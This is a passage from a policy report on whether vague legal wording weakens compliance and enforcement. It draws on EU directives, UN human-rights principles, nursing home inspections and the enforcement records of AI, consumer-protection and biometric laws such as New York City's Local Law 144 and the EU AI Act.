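Vague laws could have weaker compliance even if the wording has no effect, because political disagreement can cause both. Lawmakers who disagree often settle on vague wording that both sides can accept. The same disagreement may weaken the law later, when people who disliked it have to carry it out. For example, a divided parliament might require "appropriate" testing of AI models but give the regulator almost no staff. Companies may well ignore that duty, and requiring "six weeks" of testing instead would not fix the staff shortage.

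Negotiators may also reserve exact wording for promises that are easy to keep. Exact provisions would then have a good compliance record because they require little. A convincing study has to deal with both problems, either by measuring the politics or by finding wording that the politics did not determine.

### Twenty-one European directives

Osnabrügge and Vannoni, whose word-count measure of vagueness an earlier section describes, tried to measure the role of politics in 21 EU directives adopted between 1999 and 2003, on subjects that included electronic commerce, tobacco, laying hens and honey. Each member state must write a directive's goals into national law by a deadline, a step called transposition. The EU had 15 members at the time, and the data cover 299 directive-country pairs.

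Official records of non-compliance are incomplete, so Osnabrügge and Vannoni used data from König and Mäder, who had employed law students from the member states to compare national laws with the directives' goals. A country counted as compliant only if it transposed all of a directive's goals correctly and on time, which happened in about 65 percent of cases.

The vaguer a directive was, the fewer countries tended to transpose it correctly. The correlation was −0.45, so vagueness accounts for about a fifth of the variation in correct transposition between directives. With only 21 directives, the rough 95 percent range for the correlation is −0.02 to −0.74, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent.

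Osnabrügge and Vannoni then estimated each country's probability of compliance, controlling for other possible causes including the directive's length, the discretion it left to governments, the quality of the country's administration, changes of government, and how far the country's preferred policy was from the final one. Each additional point of vagueness lowered the probability of compliance by 0.08. Moving from a fairly exact directive (a score of 1.13) to a fairly vague one (2.50) lowered it by 0.11. Complex grammar was also associated with weaker compliance, but the association disappeared after they controlled for length.

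They acknowledge that bargaining between EU institutions can make a text vaguer, so they controlled for governments' preferences. They also repeated the analysis on the ten least controversial directives. Vagueness still went with weaker compliance, which suggests that political conflict doesn't explain the whole result. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the estimated coefficient for these ten directives ranged from −0.36 to −2.07 depending on the other factors in the model.

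Governments that had opposed a directive were no more affected by its vagueness than governments that had supported it. This is more consistent with governments honestly misunderstanding vague wording than with their interpreting it to suit their interests, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two groups.

The controls account only for the political factors that experts measured. A government may have private reasons for neglecting a directive, or a ministry may give it low priority, and neither would appear in the data. The word list is also crude. Students have to decide what a vague goal means before they can check whether a country met it, so some of the recorded failures may be disagreements about interpretation.

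The study's biggest limit for AI law is that it measures whether governments wrote correct laws on time, not whether companies obeyed those laws or regulators enforced them. The EU AI Act is a regulation, so governments do not have to transpose it. A vague duty in the Act could still confuse companies, as vague directives seem to have confused ministries, but showing this would need separate evidence.

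### A UN resolution drafted in three days

*The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) studies the Paris Principles, whose wording politics had little chance to shape. The Principles are non-binding UN standards for national human rights institutions, which are independent bodies that investigate abuses and advise governments. Fifty people from 35 countries met in Paris for three days in 1991, and few of them represented governments. Four delegates, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, wrote a draft in private. The meeting adopted it without debate on the last day, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged in 1993.

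The drafters worded some safeguards firmly and others loosely, partly by accident. For example, they knew little about Latin American ombudsmen (one person close to the negotiations recalled that "we didn't have Google"), so they worded several powers typical of those offices loosely or left them out.

Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards each of 107 countries gave its institution. The Principles recommend eight of these firmly, such as the power to investigate, and nine loosely, such as the power to hear individual complaints. They leave out the other five, such as protection from dismissal without cause. A second scholar sorted the safeguards independently and put 21 of the 22 in the same groups.

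Linos and Pegram checked whether the drafters had worded only easy safeguards firmly, which would have invalidated the comparison. Before the meeting, existing institutions had on average 63 percent of the safeguards that later received firm wording and 64 percent of those that received loose wording. Experts rated the two groups almost equally difficult to introduce, at 2.54 and 2.53 on a five-point scale. They rated the firmly worded safeguards somewhat more important, but Linos and Pegram got similar results after controlling for these ratings.

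In countries that created an institution after the meeting, a safeguard that the Principles omitted had a 55 percent chance of adoption, while one they worded firmly had a 74 percent chance. Loosely worded safeguards did no better than omitted ones. The gap between omitted and firmly worded safeguards was much larger in authoritarian states (42 versus 81 percent) than in democracies (60 versus 73 percent).

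This comparison is strong because it is between different safeguards within the same country, so a country's wealth or general attitude to human rights can't explain the gap. Linos and Pegram also compared institutions created before and after the meeting, but that comparison is weaker because the countries differ.

| Chance that an institution has the safeguard | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
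|---|---|---|
| Firm wording, democracies | 65% | 76% |
| Firm wording, authoritarian states | 65% | 81% |
| Loose wording, democracies | 65% | 64% |
| Loose wording, authoritarian states | 64% | 44% |

The fall from 64 to 44 percent suggests that authoritarian governments adopted the firmly worded safeguards and fewer of the rest. Linos and Pegram rightly treat this as tentative, since the comparison includes 30 authoritarian states, of which apparently only nine created their institutions before the meeting. Omitted safeguards also became rarer in authoritarian states, though that fall was not statistically significant.

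Chile shows how a government can use loose wording. When it created its institution in 2009, a minister argued that the Principles did not require the power to hear complaints. A UN representative objected that Chile's would be the only such institution in Latin America without that power, but the government still left it out.

The pattern in authoritarian states fits the idea that governments interpret loose wording in their own interest, since those with the most to lose from a strong watchdog distinguished most sharply between firm and loose wording. Osnabrügge and Vannoni found no such difference between supporters and opponents of a directive. This may be because EU directives are binding and the European Commission can take governments to court, so governments have less freedom to exploit loose wording than they do under a UN resolution.

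Linos and Pegram count a provision as loose if it is vague, optional or conditional, so their study tests more than vagueness. They sorted most provisions by whether the text uses "shall" or "may". A provision with "may" can be clear, so much of the difference between firm and loose provisions is in whether they bind governments, not in how precise they are. The study is good evidence that governments respond to firm wording, but it can't show how they would respond to a mandatory provision that contains a vague term, which is the more common problem in AI statutes.

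Making one duty exact could also weaken compliance with vaguer duties in the same law. If an AI law sets a 72-hour deadline for reports and asks for "appropriate" testing, a short-staffed company may put its effort into the deadline, because missing it would be easy to prove.

### Nursing homes and the reliability of broad standards

*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) reports that nursing home inspectors applied broad rules more consistently than specific ones. Braithwaite and Braithwaite had expected the opposite, which is what should happen if exact wording makes enforcement easier.

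In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes. One requires a "homelike environment", and another requires staff to respect residents' dignity. The United States had more than 500 federal standards by 1986. It cut them to 357 and then added more. Many inspectors also had to check state rules, which brought their total above a thousand.

To test the Australian standards, the researchers sent an independent inspector to each of 50 homes at the same time as the government's team. The inspector and the team each chose one of three ratings for every standard before discussing their findings. For the homelike environment standard, they gave the same rating in 88 percent of homes. The correlation between their total scores for each home was 0.93.

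American studies found much less agreement between inspection teams. In Wisconsin, state and federal teams inspected the same 20 homes about a month apart. They found 437 deficiencies in total, of which only 8 percent were cited by both teams. In Tennessee, where the second inspection came a day after the first, the second team cited only a quarter of the regulations that the first had cited. The highest American figure was 58 percent agreement on deficiencies, in a study where both teams visited 13 homes at the same time.

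The Australian percentages count every rating, including those where both sides found no problem, while the American percentages count only the problems. If the Wisconsin teams had checked 500 standards in each home, they would have given the same answer about 96 percent of the time, because they agreed that most standards had no violation. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, would be only about 0.13. The American inspections were very inconsistent even on this fairer measure, though the gap between the countries is harder to express in one number.

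Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched 103 inspections in the two countries to find out why. Nobody could check hundreds of standards in one visit, so American inspectors forgot some and concentrated on those they knew. Nurses tended to find nursing problems, and pharmacists tended to find problems with drugs. Inspectors often noticed a problem first and then searched for a regulation to cite, so the rules added to limit their discretion gave them more to choose from. The same problem could lead to one citation, several or none.

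Australian teams could discuss the evidence for all 31 standards and had to explain their ratings to the home's managers. They also asked residents what they thought, so inspectors who might never agree on what good food is could still agree on whether the residents liked it.

Specific rules also encouraged evasion. When American inspectors counted how many residents took part in activities, managers could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number. One told the researchers, "You can achieve paper compliance without real compliance." An AI law that counted safety tests or pages of documentation could invite the same response.

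The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vague wording, because the two systems also differed in the number of standards and in how inspectors worked. Australian homes were smaller, and 93 percent of Australian directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards. A shared understanding from that training may have supplied the precision the text lacked. American law also reflects a deeper distrust of officials, according to the paper, which could explain both the detailed rules and the adversarial inspections.

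An experiment in Wisconsin removes some of these differences. Teams of American professionals rated homes on just 11 criteria with a reliability of 0.78, so inconsistency was not simply an American trait. But the raters worked for researchers, and their ratings carried no penalties. The experiment is also clearer evidence for using fewer criteria than for using vaguer ones.

Inspectors who agree with one another may all be too lenient, and the Australian study did not test whether broad standards improved care or survived challenges in court. The researchers also suspected serious inconsistency between Australian states. Still, the result undermines the assumption that breaking a broad duty into many exact ones makes enforcement more predictable. Before asking the legislature for more detailed rules, an AI regulator could check how consistently its own law is applied by having two teams independently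 judge the same companies' safety documents.

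## What does the enforcement record of AI laws show?

Regulators have enforced some very broad laws against AI companies and neglected some precise ones. The table groups laws by how precisely they describe the required conduct and how actively they have been enforced. Most laws written for AI are too new to have much of an enforcement record, so the table includes older consumer protection, data protection and biometrics laws that have been used against technology companies.

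| | Little or no enforcement | Active enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Broad wording | The EU AI Act's bans on certain practices and its postponed high-risk duties; Colorado's 2024 AI Act | The US ban on deceptive practices; the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR); China's rules for generative AI |
| Exact wording | New York City's Local Law 144; Texas's biometric law before 2022 | Illinois's biometric privacy law; Texas's biometric law since 2022 |

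The selection deliberately fills all four cells, so it shows that each combination exists but not how common it is.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bans employers from screening people with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

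The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". It doesn't explain how much assistance is substantial. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had to settle that in a rule. It published a first draft in September 2022 and a second in December, after comments from employers, software developers, law firms and advocacy groups. The second draft changed the definition "to ensure greater focus". Under the final rule, the law covers a tool only if the employer does one of three things:

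- relies solely on the tool's output;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement.

Suppose an employer choosing whom to interview gives a software score 40 percent of the weight, and a CV review and a written test 30 percent each. A second employer uses the same software but gives the score 30 percent and the other two factors 35 percent each. The law covers the first employer's tool but not the second's, even if the score decides many of the second employer's close cases.

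The rule is more exact than the law, but also narrower and harder for outsiders to check. A candidate might find out that a company uses scoring software, but only the company knows how much weight it gives the score.

The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the share for the most-selected group, which gives an "impact ratio". In the city's example, the tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52 percent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44 percent), so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The city sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 could comply with Local Law 144 by publishing that figure, though the employer might still be breaking discrimination law.

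### Few employers published audits

About five months after enforcement began in July 2023, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers had no visible audit, but they did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a tool that the law covers, and others may have posted an audit that was hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

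A longer search found more audits but reached a similar result. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 44 reports covering 116 audits up to early November 2024. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten, had one of these audits. The paper contrasts this with an industry finding that over 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because some of this software doesn't score applicants and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

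The published results were mostly favourable. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 percent of the impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers also had a reason to keep bad results private. Publishing a low ratio could help someone bring a discrimination lawsuit, while the penalty for a continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Total penalties may be higher, because the law treats a failure to notify a candidate as a separate violation.

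Audit reports can also disappear. The city keeps no public collection of them, and Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers and auditors replacing old reports with new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called the enforcement system "ineffective". The city department responsible for enforcement relied mainly on complaints, and according to Hoodline (2026) it received two complaints about hiring tools in that period.

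The auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one test caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits, and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These involved the quality of the audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results.

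### Was vague wording to blame?

The review of the 32 companies helps separate vague wording from poor enforcement. These companies had all published audits, so most had presumably accepted that the law covered them, and the meaning of "substantially assist" mattered little. Both teams also applied the same rule. Some of the 17 potential violations might not survive a full investigation, but the city's staff found only 1, which suggests that they had not looked carefully.

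Lack of expertise was part of the problem. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told city council members that her department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this law. The city's technology office could have helped with the technical questions, but National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the department did not consistently ask it to, even when deciding whether the law covered a tool.

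Relying on complaints was a separate problem. Candidates are most likely to learn about the software from the employer's notice, so an employer that illegally sends no notice also makes a complaint less likely. The misrouted calls probably mattered less. If real callers got through as often as the auditors did, the two complaints that got through would imply only about eight attempts in two years.

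Wright and colleagues argue that the law doesn't let the department investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that it does. The law's text supports the Comptroller, because it lets the city's lawyers start any proceeding needed to correct a violation and doesn't require a complaint first.

Nobody knows how many of the 373 employers without a published audit broke the law, because of how the law defines a covered tool. The city's three-part test is already fairly exact, so more exact wording wouldn't necessarily help. The city could instead base coverage on something easier to observe, such as whether the software scores or ranks candidates. It could also require employers that consider themselves exempt to file an explanation that inspectors could check.

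The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because the department had received two complaints and seldom looked for violations itself. The department fully accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm offers bias audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

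WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since increased the department's budget and staff. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decision-making a priority. If cases under Local Law 144 become common without a change to the law's wording, that will be good evidence that resources and priorities were the main obstacle to enforcement.

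### The EU AI Act's first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models before release and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 1 September, the Commission sent more than 30 companies requests for information about safety, security and copyright, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

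By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These are early steps in enforcement, and no fine under the Act appears to have followed yet. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within Europe that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

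Many national governments also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to appoint the authorities that enforce most of the Act. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Denmark had still not appointed a national supervisor, although duties to disclose chatbots and manipulated images had just begun to apply. Denmark had been one of the first countries to name authorities for other parts of the Act, in 2025, so the gap probably concerned these newer duties. A count of countries that have named an authority could therefore be misleading.

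The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and several are quite vague. One forbids "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The Commission published about 140 pages of guidelines two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines aren't binding, but they settle some practical questions. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. Under the guidelines, this stops a call centre from using voice analysis to detect anger in its employees, but not in its customers.

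No national authority is known to have fined anyone for a banned practice. Vague wording might be one reason, but its effect is hard to isolate while some countries lack an authority to enforce the bans. Companies may also have stopped the most clearly prohibited practices before the bans took effect.

### How missing standards delayed the high-risk duties

Vague wording had a clearer effect on the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. These systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The Act leaves most of the detail to technical standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies that follow an officially recognised standard are presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

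The standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, and the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Companies faced having to meet broad duties in August 2026 without the documents meant to explain them. Prabhakar and colleagues list finished technical standards among the conditions for the Act to work in practice.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed duties under the AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of those duties were due to apply. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the delay is 16 months for listed uses such as hiring and 12 months for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The regulation also added two bans. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, it did not suspend any duties that already applied,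 including those for general-purpose models.

The delay shows a risk of leaving precise requirements to another body, which may not finish them on time. Parliament and the Council could have avoided this by putting exact accuracy thresholds in the Act, but suitable thresholds would have been very hard to choose for everything from CV software to medical devices.

Missing standards were only one reason for the delay. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden of digital rules, after companies and some governments called for a pause. It's impossible to know whether lawmakers would have kept the original date if the standards had been ready.

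### Colorado replaced its law before it started

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, would have been the first broad US state law on discrimination by AI. It required companies to use "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". It applied to systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Only the state attorney general could enforce it.

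Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. Legislators tried to rewrite it at a special session in August 2025 but could not agree, so they postponed it to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and focuses on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones and offering human review.

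Critics of the original law often complained about its wording, including "substantial factor" and the breadth of "algorithmic discrimination". In April 2026 xAI challenged the law in federal court, partly for being too vague, and the US Justice Department supported the challenge. The legislature replaced the law before the court could decide whether it was too vague.

Other disputes seem to have mattered at least as much. The August 2025 negotiations broke down largely over how to divide liability between companies that develop AI and those that use it. More precise drafting would not have settled this, because each side objected to paying for the other's mistakes. Businesses also complained about the cost of risk assessments. President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws criticised Colorado's law by name.

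The Colorado case is weak evidence that vagueness prevents enforcement, because the attorney general never had a chance to enforce the law and legislators removed duties as well as unclear terms. Some of the law's wording survives in Connecticut's new law, which applies from October 2027. National Law Review reports that the Connecticut law covers employment software whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision. Connecticut may therefore have the same difficulty as New York City in finding out how much employers rely on a tool.

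### Broad laws with active enforcers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" that dates from 1938 and doesn't mention AI. In September 2024 it announced five cases involving AI. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its service worked as well as a human one. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which claimed that its software detected AI-written text with 98 percent accuracy. The FTC said that tests on general text had found it to be 53 percent accurate.

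"Deceptive" is broad, but decades of cases have made it more definite. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choice. Violations are also easy to find because companies publish their claims, so an FTC lawyer can read an advertisement and ask for the evidence behind it. A New York inspector has no public evidence of how an employer weighs a score.

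The FTC's record also depends on who leads the agency. One of the five cases in 2024 was against Rytr, whose software could write product reviews containing details that users had not supplied. The FTC settled the case. In December 2025, although the wording of the statute had not changed, the FTC cancelled the order under new leadership, partly because it considered the order a burden on AI innovation.

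Data protection authorities in Europe also enforce broad duties. The GDPR requires companies to process personal data "fairly" and to have a legal basis, such as a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not override. Italy's authority used the GDPR to restrict ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release. Authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have imposed penalties totaling more than €95 million on Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet.

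However, fines are an incomplete measure of success. Clearview has no office in the EU and has disputed European regulators' authority over it, and privacy campaigners say it has ignored the fines. In Britain, a tribunal overturned a £7.5 million fine on Clearview in 2023 for lack of jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal rejected that reasoning in October 2025 and sent the case back. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. These reversals fit the concern that regulators may lose cases under broad laws, but the British dispute was about jurisdiction, and courts can also overturn fines because of procedural errors or weak evidence.

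Courts can also make a broad law easier to enforce. The GDPR gives people rights against decisions "based solely on automated processing". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. The EU's highest court ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. New York's rule-makers faced a similar question about software that influences a human decision. Their test depends on how much weight the software's output has relative to other factors, and it is easier for companies to avoid than the European court's test.

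China's rules for generative AI contain some of the broadest duties in AI law. Providers must "uphold core socialist values" and must not generate content that harms the national image. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has nevertheless enforced these rules on a large scale. It said that 302 generative AI services had registered with it by the end of 2024. It also reported action against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, many of them offering services without registration.

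Two features of the Chinese system help to explain this. Companies offering services that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch, so the regulator doesn't need to wait for complaints. A technical document also turns the law's vague duties into fairly exact targets for companies preparing to register. Under it, developers prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and their models must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample.

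The figures come from the regulator itself and don't show whether its decisions were consistent. Vague wording may even make enforcement easier in China, because companies are unlikely to persuade a court to overrule the regulator. A high number of cases therefore doesn't show that a law is good.

### The same kind of duty with different enforcers

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is much more exact. Before a company collects a fingerprint or face scan, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. Anyone whose rights the company violates can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent, or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself.

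Individuals have brought many hundreds of cases. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one about its software for recognising faces in photographs. Clearview AI settled another in 2025 by giving the people in its database a 23 percent stake in the company, which had little cash.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act worded its consent duty exactly, but it didn't specify whether a company that scanned the same employee's finger every day committed one violation or hundreds. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that each scan was a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The legislature changed the law in 2024 so that each person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same method. A precision score based only on the consent duty would not have reflected the ambiguity about how to count violations.

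Texas's biometric law also requires companies to inform people and obtain their consent, though not in writing. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The law had been in force for more than a decade before an attorney general brought the first lawsuit, against Facebook's owner Meta, in February 2022. Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024.

The two laws' main duties are similar enough to suggest that the difference in enforcement came mostly from who could sue. Illinois residents could sue without waiting for an official to take an interest. Once a Texas attorney general did take an interest, the state obtained a larger settlement from the same company than the Illinois plaintiffs had, even though the Texas consent duty had not become any more exact.

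### Have courts blocked AI laws for vagueness?

Under the US Constitution, a court can strike down a law if ordinary people have to guess what it means or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. US courts have blocked several AI laws, but in the leading decisions they did so for other reasons. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one because it violated free speech and the other because it conflicted with a federal law that protects online platforms.

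Companies have also argued that AI laws are too vague. xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, arguing, among other things, that the law didn't make clear how much detail was enough. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, but xAI could still win.

Challenging an AI law as unconstitutionally vague is difficult because US courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation with civil penalties than in criminal law or laws that restrict speech. Courts expect companies to take legal advice or ask the regulator, and an agency's guidance can resolve some uncertainty. Words such as "reasonable" have been in American law for centuries. A law can therefore score very poorly for precision and still be constitutional.

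### What a few young laws can show

These cases show that vague laws are sometimes enforced and that exact wording doesn't guarantee enforcement. They can't show whether vagueness makes enforcement less likely on average. The broad laws with active enforcers are mostly older than the AI laws, and their regulators have had years to hire staff, issue guidance and win cases. The EU AI Act's enforcement record may look quite different in ten years.

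The most informative comparisons keep the wording roughly constant while something else changes. Texas began to enforce its biometric law after more than a decade, and the FTC cancelled an order after its leadership changed. Enforcement changed in both cases although the relevant duty did not, so wording can't fully explain enforcement. New York City may soon provide another example.

To measure the effect of vagueness, researchers need one enforcer that applies both exact and vague duties to the same companies. The EU's AI Office must enforce both a fixed two-week deadline for notifying the Commission about the most capable models and much looser duties to assess and reduce those models' risks. Researchers could compare how often it investigates suspected breaches of each duty and how many of those investigations lead to a correction or a fine. They would have to account for missed deadlines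 being easier to notice than poor risk assessments, and would probably need several years of cases.

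## How can a symbolic law be told from a substantive one?

A law may go unenforced because it is new, because its drafters made mistakes, or because nobody expected it to change much. Sociologists call a law symbolic if it expresses a position or answers public demand without changing the conduct it addresses, and substantive if it does change that conduct. The text alone rarely shows which kind a law is, since a symbolic law can be binding, precise and backed by a fine.

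### Norway's housemaids and the reassured public

In 1948 Norway passed a law that limited housemaids' working hours and entitled them to overtime pay. The sociologist Vilhelm Aubert and his colleagues interviewed housemaids and housewives in Oslo soon after it took effect. Many of them knew little about the law, and breaches were common. To claim her rights, a maid had to complain about the family she worked for and often lived with. Even if she complained, the penalty clause made punishment unlikely.

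In "Some Social Functions of Legislation" (1966), Aubert traced this weakness to the parliamentary debate. Politicians praised the law as an important reform but also said it confirmed what decent employers already did. The law gave supporters a public statement of maids' rights and was acceptable to opponents because it would seldom trouble an employer. On this account, the weak penalty clause was part of the compromise, and the law might not have won a majority with a stronger one.

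The journal editorial *From the Editor* describes a similar pattern in Italian family law, where the gap between law and practice was an implicit compromise between people who could not make concessions in public. Hyde's *A Theory of Labor Legislation* examines labour laws in five European countries and treats such laws as symbolic concessions meant to restore order.

In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the political scientist Murray Edelman argued that regulatory laws often reassure the general public while organised groups get the practical benefits. A regulated industry has a lot at stake, so it keeps lobbying the regulator after the law passes. Most other people see that the government has acted and stop paying attention. His examples included American antitrust law and the regulation of public utilities. Researchers can test the theory by checking whether pressure for action falls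 after a law passes, even when the problem is as bad as before.

Fernández Blanco (2025), in *Symbolic Legislation, Efficacy, Effectiveness and Legislative Error*, argues that symbolic law need not be a trick, because legislators can sincerely believe in a law and still design it badly. In her view, every law is symbolic to some degree. A law is *predominantly* symbolic only when it fails in some way (people disobey it, authorities don't apply it, or it doesn't achieve its aim) and also has a second meaning, such as "we take this danger seriously", that at least part of the community values.

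The motives behind a law are poor evidence of its effects, because a law with strong symbolic appeal can still change conduct. The sociologist Joseph Gusfield described America's ban on alcohol in the 1920s as a way for rural Protestants to assert the superiority of their way of life, but Americans did drink less for several years.

### How companies come to define compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar, showed how a law can become symbolic after it passes, whatever its authors wanted. She began with a 1992 article on the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 and set out the full theory in her book *Working Law* (2016). The process has five steps:

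1. The legislature passes an ambiguous law. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination at work but, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains, did not clearly define it.
2. Employers respond with something visible, such as an equal opportunity office, a written policy or a grievance procedure.
3. Personnel managers, consultants and lawyers recommend these structures to other employers, sometimes exaggerating the legal risk of going without.
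4. The structures become so common that people take them to be what compliance means.
5. Judges start to accept the existence of a structure as evidence that the employer did not discriminate, without asking whether it works.

Edelman called this "legal endogeneity" because the law's meaning comes partly from the organisations it regulates. *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin's review of her book, describes the last step in harassment cases. Judges first mentioned grievance procedures occasionally, then treated them as relevant, and in 1998 the Supreme Court accepted them as part of an employer's defence.

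Her early evidence was a survey of how these structures spread among employers. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues) then studied court opinions, and *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same data to study who won. Trained law students read 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and recorded "deference" whenever a judge treated a structure as a sign of non-discrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it was inadequate.

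In the trial courts, 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s involved deference, and over 35 percent did by 1999. In the appeal courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. In one case that Krieger and colleagues describe, a company's policy required a woman to report harassment to her supervisor, the man she was accusing. The court acknowledged this but still ruled for the company, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

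Employees won at least something in 43 percent of the opinions. The odds of such a win were about two-thirds lower for each structure that a judge deferred to, after controlling for the type of case, the court and the judge's politics. An employee with a 43 percent chance would have about a 20 percent chance after one act of deference. The drop was slightly larger when a judge examined the structure and found it adequate.

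This does not prove that deference causes employers to win. A judge who has already decided for the employer might mention its grievance procedure to support the ruling. Krieger and colleagues think this cannot be the whole explanation, because the pattern was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees. But a judge hearing a weak claim may see no need to examine the employer's policies, and the written opinions alone can't rule that out.

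Some compliance structures do work. Research that Krieger and colleagues cite found that hiring and promotion plans raised the number of women and minority managers if employers were accountable to the government for the plans' goals, while diversity training had little effect.

AI laws rely heavily on the same kinds of structure, including risk assessments, safety frameworks and audits. The Texas Act even includes a version of the fifth step, a safe harbour for companies that follow a recognised framework, so the Act's effect depends heavily on how closely courts examine what those companies did.

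### Two ways an audit can fail

Organisational researchers use the word *decoupling* for a gap between a formal structure and what it is supposed to do. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds in 2012. An organisation may fail to carry out its policy, or it may carry out the policy faithfully without achieving the policy's purpose.

Suppose an employer's hiring software selects 60 percent of male applicants and 30 percent of female applicants, and a law requires a yearly bias audit. The employer has a policy without practice if its handbook promises the audit but nobody commissions one, or if the auditor tests a version of the software that the employer no longer uses. It has practice without result if a competent auditor tests the current version every year and the employer publishes the figures, but the software still selects men at twice the rate of women.

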